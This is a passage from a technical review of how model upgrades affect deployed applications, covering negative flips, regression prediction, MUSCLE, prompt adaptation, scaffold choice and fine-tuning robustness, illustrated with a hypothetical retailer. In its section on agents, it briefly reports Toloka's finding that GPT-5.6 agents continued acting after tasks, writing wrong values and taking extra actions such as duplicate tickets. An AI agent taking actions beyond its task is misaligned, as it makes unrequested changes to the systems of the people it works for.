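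Unfamiliar messages are more likely to be unsettled, so negative flips may be more common among them. The study doesn't test this because it doesn't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. The retailer's builder can test it by calculating the negative flip rate separately for last year's messages and the phone app's messages. A large OOD gain on the app messages could come with many broken cases.

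Xu and Wu also collected all the answers from one model before starting on the next, between 30 July and 13 August 2026. Their relabelling check rules out sampling luck, but not a change in OpenAI's service between one model's collection and the next.

### Agents that continue after the task is done

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compares GPT-5.5 with two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, on longer tasks. The agents had to look up records, read a company's policy, and leave a database in exactly the right state. Toloka ran each of 711 private workflows five times.

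Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public agent tests, but lower on Toloka's workflows. With medium reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 65.7% of runs, Sol in 62.0% and Terra in 57.0%. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on the hardest fifth of the workflows and fell furthest behind on moderately easy ones, so its lower score is probably not due to a lack of ability.

Toloka reviewed all 153 workflows whose results had changed strongly. In two-thirds of the regressions, the agent wrote a wrong value or did something extra, such as creating a duplicate ticket. Almost none of the regressions involved a failure to find the right information. GPT-5.5 made exact duplicate tool calls in 19% of its runs, and GPT-5.6 did so in 24% to 30%. At the retailer, the assistant might issue the correct refund and then open a second case for the same parcel.

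Toloka sells AI evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are not enough. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May but the GPT-5.6 models in July, and acknowledges that it can't rule out a hidden change in the service. However, Toloka reports that all eleven other upgrades within a model family raised the score on these workflows, so newer models do not seem to score worse on this test in general.

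### Predicting which cases will break

If a builder could tell which requests a new model was likely to handle worse than the old one, it could send those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs in five upgrades of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests.

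Negative flips were common even in upgrades that raised accuracy substantially. On a set of competition mathematics problems, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 raised accuracy by 23.6 points, but the new model failed 20% of the problems that the old one had solved. Moving from Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 raised accuracy on the same set by 1.8 points, and the new model failed 55% of the problems that the old one had solved. Sheng and Lu ran each model only once per problem, so some of these flips may be due to answers that vary from run to run.

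They tested several possible signals:

| Signal | What it measures | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability a model gives to its answer | One |
| Margin | The gap in score between a model's two best options | One |
| Attention entropy | How widely a model spreads its attention over the input | One |
| Output divergence | The difference between the models' probabilities for each option | Both |
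| Likelihood drift | How much less likely an answer is under one model than under the other | Both |
| Token divergence | The difference between the models' probabilities for each next token | Both |
| Representation drift | The difference between the models' internal representations of the same text | Both |

Likelihood drift is the old model's average loss per token on a finished answer minus the new model's. Suppose the new model writes an answer on which its average loss is 0.3 and the old model's is 0.9. The drift is 0.6, so the old model would have been unlikely to write that answer.

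A signal can look useful just because it repeats information in the new model's confidence. Sheng and Lu therefore trained one simple classifier to predict negative flips from confidence alone and another to predict them from confidence plus one further signal. They scored both on cases left out of training. The score is the chance that the classifier gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen broken case than to a randomly chosen unbroken one, so guessing scores 0.5. The signal's added value is the increase in score from the first classifier to the second.

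On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and the other single-model signals rarely helped. On the harder mathematics set, likelihood drift added 0.055 to 0.079 for three of the five upgrades and almost nothing for the other two. Drift helped most often on programming problems, but sometimes made predictions worse. On one programming test, adding drift raised the score by 0.215 for the upgrade from Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 and lowered it by 0.112 for the Mistral upgrade. Both figures are very uncertain because that test had only 10 to 17 negative flips per upgrade.

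Sheng and Lu suggest that the best signal depends on the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision, and confidence measures the model's certainty about that decision. A program can read fluently and still contain one fatal mistake, so the model may be confident in almost every token of a wrong answer. The explanation is sensible, but they present it as a hypothesis, and it doesn't account for the differences between upgrades on the same test.

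Upgrades also break some cases that the old model did not find hard. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence predicted negative flips fairly well, with scores between 0.74 and 0.84. On the two programming tests, the scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.70 and were often little better than guessing.

Predicting which answers an upgrade will make wrong is harder in a live product, where nobody knows whether the old model would have been right. If the old model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, any changed answer must be wrong, so output divergence predicts these errors almost perfectly. One version of this measure scored at least 0.94 on such questions from MMLU-Pro. When Sheng and Lu included questions that the old model had got wrong, the measure's scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.77, because a changed answer could then be a correction. Scores for using confidence as the predictor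 fell to between 0.59 and 0.63.

The same problem limits fallback to the old model. In the retailer's example, sending 100 of the 1,000 messages back at random would fix about 4 of the 40 broken cases but undo about 7 of the 70 repairs, lowering accuracy by 0.3 points. Fallback raises accuracy only if the messages sent back include more broken cases than repaired ones, and a signal that only detects changed behaviour will select both.

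Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model in three settings. When they picked these cases using signals that compare the two models, accuracy fell by 0.3 points in one setting, stayed the same in another and rose by 1.8 points in the third. The rise was about three programming problems, and Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing which had worked. Most of the signals require access to a model's internal workings or full token probabilities, which a builder using a commercial API generally doesn't have.

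A fixed rule would be more practical for the retailer. If repeated tests show that the new model mishandles partial returns, the application can keep sending them to the old model until the provider retires it.

### Training a new model to keep old right answers

Developers can try to prevent negative flips when they train the new model. One approach, which *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) traces to earlier work on model updates, is to train for accuracy while limiting the negative flip rate. Because this limit is hard to enforce exactly, researchers usually approximate it by training the new model to imitate some of the old model's outputs.

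Echterhoff and colleagues designed MUSCLE for models that a builder has fine-tuned with an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one task. When the underlying model changes, the builder first trains an ordinary adapter for the new model. MUSCLE then trains that adapter further on the same task data. For each token, the loss is

m · KL(old‖adapted) + (1 − m) · KL(new‖adapted),

where "old" and "new" are the two ordinary fine-tuned models and "adapted" is the one in training. The switch m is 1 if the adapted model's most likely token is wrong, and 0 if it is right. Training therefore pulls the model towards its predecessor where it is making a mistake, and towards the ordinary new model everywhere else.

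The table gives results for some of the upgrades, with negative flips as a share of all cases. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most plausible continuation of a text.

| Upgrade and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy | With MUSCLE | Flips before | Flips with MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2, GSM8K | 24.5% | 33.1% | 36.7% | 8.5% | 7.6% |
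| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

MUSCLE worked best when the old and new models had similar accuracy. For Llama on HellaSwag, it cut negative flips by about 40%. Part of that reduction comes from higher accuracy, since a model that makes fewer errors tends to have fewer negative flips. But total errors fell by only about a quarter, so MUSCLE seems to have especially protected the cases the old model got right.

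Imitating the old model helped little when the new model was much better. Phi 1, the old model, solved only 3.4% of the school math problems in GSM8K, so imitating it lowered accuracy by 3 points and barely changed the number of negative flips. The rate of negative flips depends heavily on the denominator. They were only 2.0% of all cases, but about 59% of the problems Phi 1 had solved.

Other researchers have extended the idea to different stages of training. *FlipGuard* (2024) constrains how a model learns from people's preferences between answers, and reports fewer negative flips and better overall performance. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to preserve how clearly the old model separated the right category from the others, but its experiments used image classifiers. *Beyond Learning* (2026) proposes transplanting layers between models to restore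 a lost ability without retraining. Merging the weights of different models is simpler, but Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that it did not reliably prevent forgetting.

A retailer that only calls a commercial API can't apply any of these methods itself, because they all change the model's weights. The provider could, but it would have to decide which customers' right answers to preserve. Imitating the old model might also bring back some of its weaknesses on unfamiliar inputs, and Echterhoff and colleagues warn that MUSCLE could pass on the old model's biases. MUSCLE also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so it would have needed changes to work for the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3.

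## Changing prompts and software to suit the new model

A retailer that can't retrain the model can still change the prompts and software around it. Rewriting prompts to suit a new model, called prompt adaptation, can recover gains that an unchanged application misses. But adapting only to familiar messages may make the application worse on unfamiliar ones.

### The model effect and the adaptation effect

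Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, split the gain from an upgrade into two parts. Write A(m, p) for the quality of the results with model m and prompt p. Then

model effect = A(new model, old prompt) − A(old model, old prompt)

adaptation effect = A(new model, new prompt) − A(new model, old prompt).

The two add up to the whole gain. In the earlier example, the retailer's parser rejected a tenth of the new model's correct answers because the model sometimes wrote a sentence before the category. Suppose the builder then adds "Write only the category" to the prompt, and the parser can now read every answer.

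| | Familiar messages | Unfamiliar messages |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old prompt | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| New model, old prompt | 79.2% | 66.6% |
| New model, new prompt | 88.0% | 74.0% |
| Model effect | −0.8 points | +6.6 points |
| Adaptation effect | +8.8 points | +7.4 points |

One added sentence accounts for all of the gain on familiar messages and about half of the gain on unfamiliar ones.

Jahani and colleagues measured both effects with image generators. In December 2023, they randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 that automatically rewrote their prompts. Each person had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts that would reproduce a given picture. The analysis included 1,893 participants, none of whom knew which model they had. The researchers used CLIP to measure how similar each prompt's images were to the target, and averaged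 the scores over ten images.

They then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, and vice versa. The table shows the change in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 running its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The model effect was 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain, and adaptation accounted for the other 49%. Participants using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer but had about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so they were probably adding useful description.

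The even split is only a rough estimate. The reported p-value for the adaptation effect (0.024) implies a 95% range of roughly 0.001 to 0.015, or 6% to 90% of the gain. The split also depends on which change comes first. Changing the prompts first would have added only 0.0020, because DALL-E 2 couldn't make much use of the longer prompts, and the model would have accounted for the other 88% of the gain. A builder usually has the new model before writing prompts for it, so the original order, with the model first, is more useful.

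Automatic rewriting erased 58% of DALL-E 3's improvement. GPT-4 rewrote each participant's prompt without seeing the target picture, often adding irrelevant details or subtly changing the meaning before the image model received it. A tool that revises the retailer's prompts using examples of failed answers would have more information than GPT-4 had, but the builder should still test its revisions.

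This is only indirect evidence for text applications. Each participant wrote for a single picture and saw the result immediately, whereas the retailer's prompt has to work for thousands of messages, and an instruction that helps with one may hurt another. Participants also wrote new prompts instead of revising two years of accumulated instructions. The experiment didn't compare familiar with unfamiliar pictures, so it didn't measure robustness to distribution shift, and the adaptation effect could be larger or smaller under shift.

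### A migration step by step

Tripathi and colleagues describe how Tursio moved its database-search product to newer models. For the retailer, their procedure would look like this:

1. Run the existing migration tests on the new model with the old prompts.
2. Find the prompt behind each failure and revise it.
3. Use the provider's prompting guide to learn what the new model needs.
4. Rerun the tests, and keep revising until they pass.
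5. Run the tests of ordinary customer traffic. If any fail, add similar cases to the migration tests and start again.

With Tursio's old prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the company's tests. Among other errors, the newer models invented column names and treated a column called TIMES_LATE as a date or time. The old prompt for extracting search filters contained a few short instructions and some examples. The new one specified the output format, told the model to infer columns that the question only implied, and gave a worked example of each kind of filter. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 100% of the tests.

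That 100% score shows that the failures were fixable, but it doesn't estimate accuracy on new questions, because the procedure repeats until every test passes. The fixes also lengthened the prompts from a few lines to a page, which can make the model follow each instruction less reliably.

Tursio's first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues say their procedure reduces this to a couple of weeks. Some of the reduction may come from experience, since the team moved to GPT-4.5-preview and GPT-4.1 one after the other and the two models shared many failures.

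Finding the failures is harder when there is no single right answer, as with the retailer's draft replies. *RETAIN* (Dixit, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows the old and new models' outputs side by side and lets the user define slices, which are groups of cases with something in common. The user sets a tolerance so that trivial differences in score don't count as regressions. GPT-4 then describes how the two sets of outputs differ, and GPT-3.5 marks the outputs that have a particular problem.

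In one study, 12 experienced prompt writers found 165 errors with RETAIN and 86 with a spreadsheet. The researchers had planted the errors, so real ones may be harder to spot. In a second task, participants had 15 minutes to move a summarisation prompt from GPT-3.5 to a small Llama model. Those using RETAIN tried more revisions and produced summaries closer to the reference texts (0.704 versus 0.625 on a text-similarity measure).

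RETAIN's marking of individual outputs was much weaker. On artificial test data, 69% of the outputs it marked had the problem, but it marked only 38% of all the outputs that had it. At those rates, if 50 of the retailer's drafts left out the refund date, the tool would catch 19 of them and wrongly mark about 9 other drafts. A builder could use it to discover a kind of error but not to count how often it occurs. Comparing two models also won't reveal a weakness they share, because if both misread Hungarian complaints in the same way, their outputs will look alike.

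### Tests for shifts that have not happened yet

Tripathi and colleagues warn that ordinary regression tests protect only the current workload, so they built a separate set of 110 questions based on hundreds of production workloads. Some questions were reworded or left part of the request implied, but few required combining database tables, because such questions depend on the customer's data.

Sampling more past traffic helps only with kinds of messages that have already occurred. If a kind of message makes up a share q of past traffic, a random sample of n messages has a (1 − q)^n chance of containing none. For a share of 0.5%, that chance is 37% with a sample of 200 and less than 1% with a sample of 1,000. If the retailer has never sold in Portugal, q is zero and no sample of past messages will include a Portuguese customer asking about Portuguese consumer law.

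Revising a prompt to improve results on familiar cases can make results on unfamiliar ones worse. Suppose the new model asks customers too many questions, so the builder adds "Never ask the customer a question" to the prompt. Accuracy rises from 84% to 88% on last year's detailed messages, but falls from 72% to 66% on the app's terse messages, where a question is often the right response. The adaptation effect is +4 points on familiar messages and −6 on unfamiliar ones, but a builder who tests only on last year's traffic will see only the gain.

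Trying many prompts also tends to make the best one look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 prompts are all truly 80% accurate, and the builder tests each on 100 cases. If luck affected each score independently, the best score would be about 87% on average. The scores would be less spread out if every prompt were tested on the same cases, but the best score would still tend to be too high.

A shifted test set can reveal both problems if the builder sets part of it aside during revision. The retailer could write cases for changes it expects, such as a new country, a shorter return window, unusual combinations of vouchers and gifts, and a parcel lookup that times out. It could use half of each group to revise the prompts and the other half only for the final comparison.

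Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, give an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers by running their code. The ordinary test has 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science. For the shifted test, they assembled 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics. These scores are for models with the same scaffold and medium reasoning:

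| Model | Ordinary tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 89.5% |

Moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3-Codex raised the ordinary score by one task and lowered the shifted score by two. A real loss would matter to a builder, but two tasks are far too few to establish one. Nadgir and colleagues conclude only that near-perfect accuracy carried over to other fields. In their final round of checking, they reviewed tasks that agents had failed and removed five that contained errors. Even if every removal was justified, checking only failed tasks for errors tends to raise the scores.

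### Crossing models with scaffolds

Besides prompts, a builder can change the rest of the scaffold, which determines which tools the model has, how it receives information about errors and when it stops. If a new model gains 10 points with one scaffold and 2 with another, the interaction between model and scaffold is 8 points. If the interaction is zero, the upgrade produces the same gain with either scaffold.

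Nadgir and colleagues ran the ordinary CORE-Bench tasks with several scaffolds. CORE-Agent was built for this benchmark, Claude Code is from Anthropic, Codex CLI is from OpenAI, and OpenCode is an open-source alternative.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gain from upgrade | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | +17.9 points | 51.3% |
| Claude Code | 89.7% | 92.3% | +2.6 points | – |
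| OpenCode | 82.1% | 82.1% | 0 | 84.6% |
| Codex CLI | – | – | – | 94.9% |

Upgrading from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 increased the number of tasks solved by seven, one or none, depending on the agent software. Reasoning settings explain part of this variation. With OpenCode, Opus 4.5 used extended reasoning and Opus 4.6 did not, which may have hidden a gain. Neither model used it with CORE-Agent, so the 17.9-point gain there is a fairer comparison.

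CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4. With it, GPT-5.4 read answers from images of charts in 56% of runs, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, often after failing to run the original code. Across all the models, agents that repaired the code succeeded 95% of the time, while those that rewrote it from scratch succeeded 68%. The difference was similar on tasks where some agents repaired the code and others rewrote it.

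An upgrade can matter more or less than the choice of scaffold, depending on the models. *OfficePrism* (2026) tested successive models on business tasks in ten configurations (five scaffolds with two set-ups each). Kimi K3's worst score (66.7%) was higher than Kimi K2.6's best (66.0%), so every configuration gained from the upgrade. Moving from Qwen3.6-Max to Qwen3.7-Max raised the median score by only 0.4 points, while the older model's scores ranged from 54.0% to 71.2% depending on the configuration. A builder using one of the weaker configurations could have gained far more from changing the scaffold than from that upgrade.

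*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models in 21,730 runs. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models with one called SeeAct. A builder switching between these providers might therefore see a loss that a different scaffold would avoid. Task-specific scaffolds also beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a programming test. The models are now old, but these results are a reason to test a generic scaffold before replacing specialised software with it.

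*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the interaction between model and scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in its safety tests. The scaffold's effect depended more on the task than on the model. A scaffold that splits a problem into pieces and combines the answers lowered scores by about 19 points on a test of truthfulness, but raised them by about 8 on a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. The interaction may be weaker on safety questions than on long tasks with tools, where the scaffold affects every step.

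### What a public ranking says about one product

These interactions limit what a builder can learn from a public ranking of models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate how reliable its rankings are, on a scale from 0 (all noise) to 1. On the nine benchmarks, rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with its scaffold, scored between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841.

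Adding tasks barely helps, because it doesn't average out how well each model suits the scaffold. With unlimited tasks and n scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models can't exceed

V_model / (V_model + V_fit / n).

Here V_model is the variation between models that persists across scaffolds, and V_fit is the variation that arises because some models work better with certain scaffolds. If the two are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited extra tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. The data include few scaffolds for each benchmark, so some of their estimates are very uncertain.

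The same problem affects plain text questions. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) tested models with 26 combinations of prompt format and scoring method. One model came first in 16 of them, another in 8, and two others in one each. Comparing the old and new models with only one model's prompt may therefore favour that model.

The retailer only has to compare the systems it might deploy, rather than find out which model is better in general, and it should run each case several times. Those systems include the old model with the revised software, because some of the improvement may come from the software alone.

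### Whether better models need less scaffolding

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The study tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA's web and file tasks. The first scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third writes a full plan before carrying it out. The table shows the gap between each Claude model's best and worst scaffold.

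| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |

The prediction held on easier tasks but not on harder ones. Opus, the strongest of the three models, scored 56% on the harder tasks with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer.

These figures exclude runs that hit a particular software error at the provider. If those runs count as failures, Opus's gap on harder tasks shrinks to 14 points. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so the gap isn't purely due to the scaffold's structure. All the models ran without extended reasoning, and a model that plans internally might gain less from a separate planner.

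*Harness-Bench* (2026) found similarly mixed results across ten models and seven scaffolds. On one measure of success, better models' scores varied less between scaffolds (a correlation of −0.73), but on the share of tasks completed with full credit, there was almost no relationship (+0.16). Neither study shows that scaffolds will become unnecessary as models improve, though both mainly compare different models rather than one model with its successor.

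Adding a scaffold can sometimes improve performance more than upgrading the model. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold often beat the larger GPT-5.4 without one, though this comparison doesn't show how much the same scaffold would have helped the larger model. Results on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games suggest that even a very strong model can benefit greatly from a scaffold that retains its reasoning.

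### What to keep and what to remove

Retrieval remains necessary when the application depends on facts missing from the model's training data, such as the retailer's current returns policy or a customer's order. Failed retrieval can also limit the gain from an upgrade. Suppose the assistant can answer a policy question only if it retrieves the right passage, and it does so for 60% of Portuguese questions. If the old model answers 80% of that 60% correctly and the new one 95%, the application's accuracy rises only from 48% to 57%. Better retrieval for Portuguese would help more than another model upgrade.

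A check on the model's work may become less useful as the model improves. Suppose a second model reviews every draft, catching half of the wrong ones and mistakenly stopping 5% of the right ones. If the old model gets 80% of parcel questions right, the review catches 10 wrong drafts per 100 and stops 4 right ones. If the new model gets 96% right, the same review catches 2 wrong drafts and stops about 5 right ones. But if the new model gets only 74% of the app's messages right, the review still catches 13 wrong drafts per 100 and stops about 4 right ones. A builder who tested only the parcel questions might remove a check that is still useful for unfamiliar messages.

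Some evidence suggests that checking work and recovering from errors help agents. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents which verified their work were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is a correlation, and agents may have more time to verify their work on easier tasks. In Starace's harder tasks, agents that encountered a tool error still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with the reviewer scaffold and 51% with the planning scaffold. Differences in tools could explain some of this gap.

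A scaffold can hurt performance when it doesn't suit the model or when its instructions conflict with the task's. On GAIA's easier tasks, Haiku scored only 22.6% with a scaffold that made it write a full plan first, 23 points below its score with its best scaffold. With the same design, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder tasks, the best result of any model. In one benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the task required agents to leave the answer blank if they couldn't find it, but the scaffold required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents gave their explanation as the answer and lost marks.

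*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 pairings of models and scaffolds and linked much of the variation among them to how a scaffold reports failures, resumes interrupted work and decides that a task is finished. It ran each task only once and didn't match all the settings, so these explanations still need testing. They are consistent with Toloka's finding that GPT-5.6 made more duplicate tool calls than GPT-5.5. Software that blocks a second ticket for the same parcel would therefore have become more useful after that upgrade.

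The builder can test each part of the software by running the new model with and without it, on both familiar and unfamiliar messages. If removing an old workaround doesn't change the score on either kind of message, the application can do without it. This test isn't enough to judge a hard limit on refunds, which may prevent an expensive mistake even if it never affects an ordinary test.

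## How fine-tuning affects an application's robustness

A builder can fine-tune a model as well as change the prompts and software around it. For example, the retailer could train the model further on last year's messages, each paired with the right category. Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on similar messages but can lower it on unfamiliar ones. It also ties the application to one version of the model. In this section, the reference distribution is the fine-tuning data, so last year's messages are ID and messages from the phone app are OOD.

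### How narrow training data can distort a model

Early evidence of this trade-off came from image models. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained model. Linear probing trains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal features into an answer. Full fine-tuning trains every layer. Averaged over ten datasets, full fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy (85% vs. 83%) but lower OOD accuracy (59% vs. 66%).

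A variation on the earlier refund classifier, again trained only on English messages, shows why. Suppose each word's weight is the word's feature multiplied by a head shared by all words. Pretraining gave "refund" and the Portuguese "reembolso" each a feature of 1. The right weight for both words is 4, and the head starts at 0.

- **Linear probing** raises the head to 4, so both words get the right weight.
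- **Full fine-tuning** raises the head and the English feature together. With very small training steps, they settle at about 1.88 and 2.13, which multiply to 4. The Portuguese feature stays at 1, so "reembolso" gets a weight of only 1.88.

Both classifiers handle English perfectly, but the second gives the Portuguese word less than half the weight it needs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion and prove that it occurs in simple two-layer networks. Stopping training early doesn't prevent it.

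Their remedy is to train the head first and then all the layers. In the example, the head would already be 4 when full fine-tuning began, so nothing would need to change. In the image experiments, this two-step method beat ordinary full fine-tuning by 1 point in distribution and 10 points out of distribution.

The problem arises only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. When the shifted test closely resembled the original one, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing on both tests. A language model that writes its answers also keeps its existing output layer during fine-tuning, so a badly chosen initial output layer is probably less of a problem.

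### Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights

Training only the head can also make a model less robust than it was before fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) reports that CLIP without fine-tuning scored 76.2% on ImageNet and averaged 73.3% on five shifted tests. Training a new head on ImageNet raised the ImageNet score to 85.4% but lowered the shifted-test average to 71.8%. Among the shifted tests, accuracy rose by about 6 points on ImageNetV2, which closely reproduces the original test, but fell by about 5 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions.

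Wortsman and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the whole model and then average its weights with the original ones:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_tuned.

For example, if fine-tuning moved one weight from 0.2 to 0.6, setting α to 0.5 would make it 0.4. Averaging unrelated networks this way usually produces a useless model, but here the fine-tuned network started from the original, and accuracy stayed high at every value of α between 0 and 1. The averaged models scored 4 to 6 points higher under shift than models from earlier fine-tuning methods, and 1.6 points higher on ImageNet. An α of 0.5 was close to the best choice in many experiments.

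They also found that small changes to the training settings could greatly affect accuracy under shift, and that ID accuracy didn't predict which settings were best.

A builder needs access to the weights to average them, and control over which layers to train to use the two-step method. Builders have both with an open model. Companies that offer fine-tuning of a closed model through an API usually let builders supply examples and change a few settings, but don't give them the weights.

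### Fine-tuning closed models through an API

Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested whether API fine-tuning has the same drawback. The task was natural language inference, or judging whether one text follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples from the SNLI dataset, repeated the training five times and averaged the results.

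| Model | SNLI (ID) | Harder OOD sets | Other OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, untuned | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, untuned | 82.4% | 76.9% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6% | 65.9% | 81.4% |

Fine-tuning raised ID accuracy by 7 to 10 points, but on the harder OOD sets it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by about 5 points and Gemini's by about 11. Gemini's largest drop was on implied meanings, from 85.1% to 58.8%. However, both models improved on MNLI, a dataset of the same general kind as SNLI. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on 20,000 examples instead of 5,000 made it slightly more accurate on SNLI and slightly less accurate on both groups of OOD sets.

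Stacey and colleagues defined the harder datasets as those on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini scored below 70%, which probably exaggerates the model's loss on them. Averaging all 11 OOD datasets avoids this problem, and accuracy still falls by about 4 points for GPT-4o mini and 5 for Gemini.

Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole loss. The untuned models were given three worked examples and reasoned step by step, while the fine-tuned ones learned to answer without writing out their reasoning. Some of the OOD loss could come from removing the reasoning, which made a large difference in the card games described earlier. Under the default settings, Gemini also went through the data 13 times and GPT-4o mini only twice, which might explain why Gemini lost more. Earlier studies that Stacey and colleagues cite have mixed results on whether fine-tuning generalises better or worse than putting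 examples in the prompt.

Fine-tuning may be worthwhile even if it does reduce OOD performance. With GPT-4o mini's figures, it raises overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 59% of inputs resemble the harder OOD sets. But if the retailer's Portuguese customers send only 5% of messages, fine-tuning could make the service much worse for them while overall accuracy rises.

### Choosing better training examples

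A builder without access to the weights can still choose the training data. Stacey and colleagues kept the total at 10,000 examples and replaced up to 15% of them. Some replacements were harder examples from SNLI that a fine-tuned model was most uncertain about or got wrong, or that the untuned model rated as difficult. They also made harder examples by joining several statements about the same text. Other replacements were new examples that the untuned model wrote about other subjects.

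These are the results for GPT-4o mini:

| Training data | SNLI (ID) | Harder OOD sets | Other OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 85.0% | 64.8% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary examples only | 92.5% | 59.6% | 79.6% |
| Some uncertain examples | 92.8% | 61.1% | 80.3% |
| Some joined statements | 92.6% | 60.8% | 78.9% |
| Some examples rated difficult | 92.7% | 60.5% | 79.9% |
| Some misclassified examples | 92.3% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
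| Some short generated examples | 92.5% | 58.8% | 83.3% |
| Some long, complex generated examples | 92.3% | 60.9% | 82.2% |

No method restored accuracy on the harder sets to its level before fine-tuning. Training on the long, complex examples recovered about a quarter of that loss for both GPT-4o mini and Gemini, and most of GPT-4o mini's loss on the other OOD sets. For Command R, it slightly lowered accuracy on the harder sets compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

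Choosing training examples the model is uncertain about has a small but fairly well-supported benefit. Across 20 training runs, it raised accuracy on the harder sets by 0.9 points, a statistically significant gain. This method requires the model's output probabilities, which were available for GPT-4o mini but not for the other two models.

Misclassified examples helped least, perhaps because many had the wrong label. One of the researchers checked 50 of them and disagreed with the label on 54%, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI examples. To reduce errors in the generated examples, Stacey and colleagues had the model label each one eight times and kept only those on which all eight labels agreed. Filtering the long, complex examples this way raised accuracy on the harder sets by 2.3 points.

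Writing examples about the same subjects as a test set didn't further improve results on that test. The generated examples may therefore have helped by making the training data more varied, rather than by covering the test's subjects. The retailer might benefit from adding long or ambiguous messages on many topics, even if it can't predict what app customers will write. It would still need to check the labels and compare the fine-tuned model with the untuned one on app messages.

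### How real users' prompts change

The inference tests use datasets researchers assembled, whereas the retailer wants to know how its own customers' messages will change. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They created 192 settings in which the training and test prompts came from different periods, user groups or places. They grouped users by when they had started using the service and how often they used it.

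To measure how far the prompts had shifted, they used several measures, including MAUVE. It works as follows:

1. A language model converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
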